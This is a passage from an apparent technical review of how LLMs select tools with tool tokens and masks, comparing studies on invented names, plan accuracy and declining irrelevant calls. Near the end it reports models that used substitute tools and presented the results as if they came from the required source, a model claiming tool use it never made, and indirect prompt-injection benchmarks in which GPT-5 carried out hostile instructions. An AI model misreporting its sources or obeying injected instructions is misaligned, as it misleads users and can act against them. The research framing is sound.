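The effect of the training method is less clear. Hathidara and colleagues conclude that LoRA generally preserves a model's ability to produce tool tokens without the mask, but in their I1 results LoRA raised the ratio in two of five comparisons (for example, from 0.69 to 0.89) and lowered it in the other three (for example, from 0.75 to 0.55).

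Two studies compare results with and without a mask on tool names written as text. In Lee's experiment with three Qwen3 models, the mask increased correct tool choices in all six combinations of model and language, in one case by 32.5 points. In the other study, Lee and colleagues attribute a large gain with Qwen2.5-7B to the removal of format errors. Both studies measure how often the model chose the right tool, so an invented name counts the same as a malformed answer or a real but unsuitable tool. The test of ToolDec on ToolLLM is more direct because it counted faulty calls before and after adding the constraint, but it counted invented names together with bad arguments.

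Lee also records how much probability the model gives to forbidden first tokens, which would be 60% in the earlier example about rain in Oslo. The total is a minimum because it includes only the most likely tokens. Reporting it alongside a rate of 0.00% like GRAFT's would show whether the mask rarely corrected the model or did so at almost every step.

None of these studies measures invented names in a large current model. Hao and colleagues used a model with 13 billion weights, Wang and colleagues one with eight billion, and Gao and colleagues one with three billion. Wang and colleagues also trained ToolGen on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights and found that retrieval and task completion levelled off at around seven billion, but they don't report invented names by size. In *The Tool Decathlon*, the leading models of 2025 rarely got a tool's name wrong even when they wrote it as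 text, so a mask would have much less to correct in them than in these small models.

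## Errors that remain when every named tool exists

With Llama-3.2-3B, GRAFT names only tools that exist, yet many of its plans are wrong. Gao and colleagues report that it predicts the whole sequence of tools correctly for 74.8% of Multimedia requests and 41.8% of ToolBench requests, so 126 of the 500 Multimedia plans and 291 of the 500 ToolBench plans are wrong. Tool tokens and a mask guarantee only that the tool exists. A valid call must also have arguments in the right format, and an appropriate call must be valid and do what the user wanted and was allowed to do.

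### Real tools in wrong plans

The 74.8% is an exact-match score, which counts a plan as correct only if it uses the same tools as the reference plan in the same order. In the earlier example of a video's sound, the reference plan was Video_to_Audio, Voice_Changer, Audio_to_Image, Image_Colorizer. A plan without Voice_Changer scores zero, although it would run and produce a picture of the unaltered sound. A different plan that served the user equally well would also score zero, so exact match can understate how often plans are useful.

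Long plans are less likely to succeed on this measure because every tool must be correct. If a model has a 93% chance of choosing each tool correctly, it gets a four-tool plan entirely right only about 75% of the time. On Multimedia, GRAFT chose the correct first tool in 90% of plans, but the correct first three in only 76% of the plans that needed at least three.

Gao and colleagues also measure the legality of the order, using their map of which tools can follow which. For a plan of $K$ tools $t_1$ to $t_K$, it is

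$$\text{legality} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} a_k$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the map has an arrow from $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$ and 0 if it doesn't. The plan without Voice_Changer should score 1, because Audio_to_Image can use the sound that Video_to_Audio extracts.

The closest comparison is with ToolGen, which has no training on tool order. These are the results with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Dataset | Tools | ToolGen: exact plans | ToolGen: allowed steps | GRAFT: exact plans | GRAFT: allowed steps |
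|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 23 | 57.2% | 96% | 62.4% | 99% |
| Multimedia | 40 | 67.8% | 91% | 74.8% | 99% |
| UltraTool | 260 | 58.6% | 92% | 65.2% | 95% |
| ToolBench | 612 | 33.0% | 31% | 41.8% | 36% |

GRAFT's extra training adds 5 to 9 points, so some of ToolGen's errors come from not knowing how tools connect. Most of the errors remain, however. A larger model, Mistral-7B, hardly changes GRAFT's results on Multimedia (74.2%) or ToolBench (42.6%). (GPT-5.4 wrote the requests for this selection of 612 ToolBench tools.)

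GRAFT's legality of 36% on ToolBench is hard to interpret. The map allows every step of a correct plan, and 41.8% of the plans were correct, so legality should be at least 41.8%. The legality formula is undefined for a plan with only one tool, and counting those plans as zero would explain the discrepancy.

### Short requests

GRAFT's training and test requests come from the same datasets, split at random, and ToolGen's tests also resemble its training data. Real users may phrase requests differently. Hathidara and colleagues therefore tested tool tokens on 500 short requests such as "Create a branded short link for our product page". They picked tools from ToolBench, found the 13 most similar tools to each, and had a Claude model write requests that one or more of the 14 could serve. A third of the requests have one right tool, a third have two or three, and the rest have at least four.

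The researchers trained Gemma3-4B in five ways. One copies ToolGen, and another adds a fixed instruction before each input. The "extra exercises" in the table are the reversed and multiple-choice exercises described earlier. In the version with two tokens per tool, these exercises also train the model on each token separately.

Recall at 50 measures how many of the right tools appear among the model's 50 highest-ranked outputs. The recall figures below were measured with the mask. The last two columns give the ratio of unmasked to masked recall.

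| Version | I1 requests | Short requests | Ratio on I1 | Ratio on short requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of ToolGen | 95.7% | 43.8% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| With an instruction | 94.5% | 43.2% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Instruction and extra exercises | 95.3% | 44.4% | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Two tokens, instruction | 90.8% | 27.1% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Two tokens, instruction and extra exercises | 92.3% | 30.9% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
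| Keyword search | 27.8% | 32.4% | – | – |
| Embedding search | 47.0% | 55.6% | – | – |

The copy of ToolGen falls from 95.7% to 43.8%. An ordinary embedding search, which compares the vector of a request with those of the tool descriptions, scores 55.6% on the short requests without any training on these tools. Even when exactly one tool is right, the versions with one token per tool include it in their 50 outputs only 58% to 64% of the time.

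The embedding search's lead may be smaller than it looks, because the search methods and the tool-token models may have been scored differently. The paper's formula counts a request as a success if the list includes any right tool. The search methods' scores on the 100 I3 requests fit this formula, since they are whole numbers (23% and 38%). The tool-token models have scores such as 84.6% on the same requests, which are possible only with partial credit for finding some of the right tools. If the scoring did differ, it favoured the search methods on the two thirds of short requests that have several right tools.

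Much of the fall comes from the kind of requests used in training. Hathidara and colleagues retrained the copy of ToolGen on about 285,000 pairs of short requests and tools. Its recall rose from 43.8% to 87.8% on the short test requests but fell on ToolBench's own requests, from 95.7% to 86.6% on I1 and from 84.6% to 61.8% on I3. The same generator wrote both the new training requests and the short test requests, so recall on requests from real people would probably be lower than 87.8%.

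### Factual questions about each token

A model may find the right tool without knowing what the tool does. Hathidara and colleagues tested models' knowledge of tools with 496 multiple-choice questions and 500 yes/no questions, such as whether "this tool" processes images. The model sees the tool's token but not its name. The scoring compares only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the model can't lose points for answering in the wrong format.

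After query training, the fully fine-tuned Gemma3-4B models answered 20% to 31% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and 34% to 50% of the yes/no questions. The copy of ToolGen scored 50.0% on the yes/no questions, the same as a model that always gives the same answer. Hathidara and colleagues compare such a model to a lookup table because it connects requests with tokens but has learned little about the tools.

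The copy of ToolGen had known more before query training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this stage.

| Model | Multiple choice: before | After | Yes/no: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, copy of ToolGen | 55.4 | 31.4 | 57.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, extra exercises | 32.9 | 29.8 | 60.2 | 50.2 |
| Gemma3-4B, extra exercises, LoRA | 44.8 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 56.4 |
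| Qwen3.5-4B, extra exercises | 74.0 | 72.8 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, extra exercises, LoRA | 75.0 | 76.4 | 62.4 | 65.6 |

Query training thus erased much of what the copy of ToolGen had learned from the documentation. Training on short requests didn't prevent the loss, and left the model's multiple-choice score at 26.0%. Hathidara and colleagues therefore blame the training objective, which rewards producing the right token but not retaining other facts.

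However, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma3-12B kept nearly all of their multiple-choice accuracy in these versions. Qwen gets 73% of the multiple-choice questions right but does barely better than guessing on the yes/no questions. Some multiple-choice options may be easy to guess from the wording alone. The results compare the models with random guessing, but a better baseline would be the same model before it learned any tool tokens.

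Description training teaches new facts. Hathidara and colleagues repeated the training with 8,283 private business tools that could not have been in Gemma3-4B's earlier training data. For two groups of these tools, the model correctly answered 50% and 52% of multiple-choice questions and 67% and 80% of yes/no questions.

How much the later loss matters depends on the system. ToolGen fetches a tool's documentation after the model picks its token, so the model doesn't need to remember the parameters. GRAFT's models write a whole plan without seeing any documentation, so a forgotten fact could lead to the wrong tool. Across 14 trained models, those with higher multiple-choice scores before query training tended to have better recall on short requests afterwards (a correlation of 0.79). But the models come from three base models, so a stronger base model could explain both results.

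### How a mask can hide these gaps

The earlier comparison of one-token and two-token identifiers showed that testing with a mask can hide how often a model fails to produce tool tokens without one. A mask also removes an error signal. When a model calls get_forecast and no such tool exists, the lookup fails and the developer sees the error. Under a mask, the same confusion may lead the model to call get_past_weather, which runs and returns an old record instead of the forecast the user needs. The nonexistent-tool rate doesn't count this mistake, so it falls to zero in both the logs and the evaluation.

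The ratio of unmasked to masked recall can also be high when a model misses most of the right tools. The copy of ToolGen has a ratio of 0.85 on short requests, although its recall there is only 43.8%. A model that finds 10% of the right tools both with and without the mask would have a perfect ratio of 1.

### When no available tool fits

If a mask permits only tool tokens, the model has to name a tool even when none is suitable. For example, a model with only get_weather, get_past_weather and convert_currency must choose one of them when a user asks for a train to Oslo.

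Models often call irrelevant tools even when they are free to decline. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a *Spider-Man* game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The only available tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. It takes a title and a region, and the request contains both, so the model can make a valid call to a tool that checks the wrong store.

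The researchers built 5,050 such cases and tested five models of 4 to 14 billion weights, measuring how often the token that opens a tool call was the most probable next token. When they paired requests with random tools, this happened in under 0.2% of cases. When the details in the request matched the tool's parameters, it happened in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, depending on the model. With up to four more matching parameters, the rate rose to as much as 90.4%.

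To check that matching parameters caused these calls, Liu and colleagues replaced one parameter in each tool with one the request didn't mention. Calls fell by 58% with Qwen3-8B and by 83% with Watt-Tool-8B. A test with random tools can therefore make a model look far better at declining to call a tool than it is. These calls can also do harm. If a user wants a refund and the only tool transfers money, a valid call could send a payment.

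A model may use a different tool from the one a task requires without revealing this in its final answer. *AgentAbstain*, a 2026 benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes a case in which the researchers removed the tool a task required for reading financial-aid applications. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and reported their conclusions as if these came from the required source. This is one of 25 cases chosen as illustrations, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

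### Stronger reasoning can make declining harder

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason better also makes it more likely to use tools it shouldn't. They wrote two sets of 296 requests, each impossible to answer without a specific tool that the model lacks. In one set, the model has no tools and the user asks for the missing tool by name. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses.

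The table shows the percentage of responses that DeepSeek-R1 marked as hallucinations.

| Comparison | Weaker reasoning: no tools | Irrelevant tool | Stronger reasoning: no tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training to reason about tools | 34.8 | 54.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off and on | 4.1 | 36.2 | 5.4 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 | 33.8 | 17.6 | 42.6 |
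| Kimi-K2, standard and thinking versions | 1.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 21.3 |

The direction is the same in every row, but some differences are small. With no tools, for example, the increase for Qwen3-8B was only four responses out of 296.

The study in the first row has the best control. Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same tasks with the same rewards, but did not have it write out its reasoning before each call. The rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. Training on school maths without tools also increased both rates. The researchers conclude that the effect comes mainly from the reasoning, not from reinforcement learning or practice with tools.

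The model that reasoned about tools also became better at using them when they were available. Its score on a separate benchmark of longer tool-use conversations rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. All its training tasks could be solved with the supplied tools, so it had no practice in declining, which may explain part of the increase in hallucinations.

These models wrote their calls as text without a mask, so the results don't show how often a model with tool tokens would make the same mistakes. The judge also counted direct answers as hallucinations, because nobody could know the answer without the missing tool. The rates therefore include responses with no tool call.

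A mask would change the form of these errors more than it would prevent them. If the only permitted tool token were for the irrelevant calculator, a model that would have invented a weather tool might call the calculator instead. A mask on tool names also doesn't restrict ordinary text, so a model with no tools available could still claim to have used one. In one response, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it had used a restaurant tool and gave a made-up address in "Foodville".

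When Yin and colleagues told the trained Qwen2.5-7B not to use tools that weren't provided, its hallucination rates fell only from 90.2% to 87.5% and from 100% to 98.9%. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses reduced them to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the model's average reward on solvable tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The rejected responses had included needless refusals, to stop the model from becoming too cautious.

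### Tokens that let the model decline

The simplest fix for a forced choice is to allow a token that means "no tool". The model must still learn when to use it, as the earlier experiment with "None" in the grammar showed.

Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*, added two tokens to Breeze-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The model begins every response with one of these tokens, which commits it to either answering directly or using a tool. A program could combine this with tool tokens by allowing only these two tokens at the start of a response, then applying the mask for tool names only if the model chooses to use a tool.

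The tokens also make it easy to create training examples. If a request needs function A and the available functions are A, B and C, the developer removes A and trains the model to produce the token for a direct answer. Nobody has to write the answer itself. Chen and colleagues made 1,000 examples this way and added them to 220,000 others.

They tested putting the list of functions either in a separate section of the prompt or in the general instructions. The table shows how often the model correctly declined to call a function when none was relevant, and how often its calls were correct when one was.

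| Version | Separate section: declined | Correct calls | General instructions: declined | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 49.6% | 85.3% | 39.6% | 85.9% |
| With the two tokens | 37.5% | 85.3% | 47.5% | 84.6% |
| With the tokens and 1,000 examples | 57.5% | 84.8% | 65.4% | 83.4% |

The tokens alone made declining worse in one setting and better in the other. The examples improved declining in both settings but lowered correct calls by up to 2.5 points compared with the original training. Chen and colleagues didn't test similar examples without the tokens, so most of the gain may come from training the model to decline.

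Preference training can help too. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested whether models know when to call a tool, ask the user for more information or admit that the available tools can't answer. Training a model to prefer the right response improved its results considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Yakovlev, Nikolenko and Bout (2024), in *Toolken+*, added a reject option to ToolkenGPT, which tends to call tools too often. When ToolkenGPT picks a tool token, the program pauses and takes the $k$ most likely tools. It puts their documentation into the prompt, then has the model choose again from these tools and a "reject" token:

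$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W' h + m)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W'$ holds a second set of vectors for the tools and the reject token, and $m$ masks the tools not among the $k$ candidates. If the model picks "reject", it continues with ordinary text.

This extra training changes only the vectors in $W'$. Yakovlev and colleagues split the training data in two, train ToolkenGPT on one half and collect its needless calls on the other. They use these calls as the examples for "reject", so the model is trained on its own mistakes.

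In one of their maths problems, Haley is 26 and Geb is 10 years younger than half Haley's age. ToolkenGPT divided 26 by 2 to get 13, then called the addition tool and got 23. With the reject option, the model rejected that call and wrote that Geb is "10 less than that". It then called the subtraction tool and got the right answer, 3. Both calls were valid, but the extra words made it easier to recognise that subtraction was the appropriate one.

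The table shows the percentage of correct results on three tasks. The maths test used only the reject option, with $k = 1$, and the test of choosing from about 200 tools used only reranking. In VirtualHome, the method reranked the three most likely objects.

| Model | Maths: ToolkenGPT | Toolken+ | Tool choice: ToolkenGPT | Toolken+ | VirtualHome: ToolkenGPT | Toolken+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
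| Vicuna-7B | 16.9 | 18.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 62 | 48 |
| Vicuna-13B | 18.4 | 19.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 34 | 58 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 11.7 | 12.8 | 64.2 | 69.2 | 44 | 56 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 8.8 | 9.6 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 18 | 54 |

The reject option raised maths scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points. With the two Llama models, ToolkenGPT had done worse than ordinary four-example prompting, which scored 12.7% and 10.3%. The reject option made up for this loss in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Reranking improved tool choice by about 2 to 5 points. The VirtualHome results vary much more, partly because the benchmark has only 50 test tasks. Vicuna-7B solved seven fewer of them with Toolken+.

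Rejecting a call takes almost no extra time, but reranking is slow because the model has to read documentation. With Vicuna-7B, reranking three tools took 2.6 times as long as ToolkenGPT, and reranking ten took 4.1 times as long. Reranking three tools also gave the best accuracy for the top choice. Reranking can't recover a tool missing from the candidates, so a request that ToolkenGPT badly misinterprets will still fail.

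### Real tools and hostile instructions

A call can also be valid and fit the text the model has read, but serve someone other than the user. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or tool results that become part of the model's input. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. The email tool exists and the user has permission to use it, so even a mask that permits only that user's tools would allow the call.

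AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark of such attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, in settings such as banking and travel, and that the agent can carry out the attacker's task with the tools it already has. An attack can therefore succeed without the agent inventing a tool name. The benchmark checks the agent's calls and their effects to see whether the attack succeeded.

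*INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested a range of models on tasks with hostile instructions in files, tool outputs and other inputs. A language model judged 19.6% of the runs to be compromised, and a simpler automatic check found 15.4%. GPT-5 often treated the hostile instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so many users would have had little reason to suspect anything. Whether or not a model uses dedicated tool tokens, preventing calls that follow hostile instructions requires limits on what a tool may do and for whom, such as asking the user to approve a payment.
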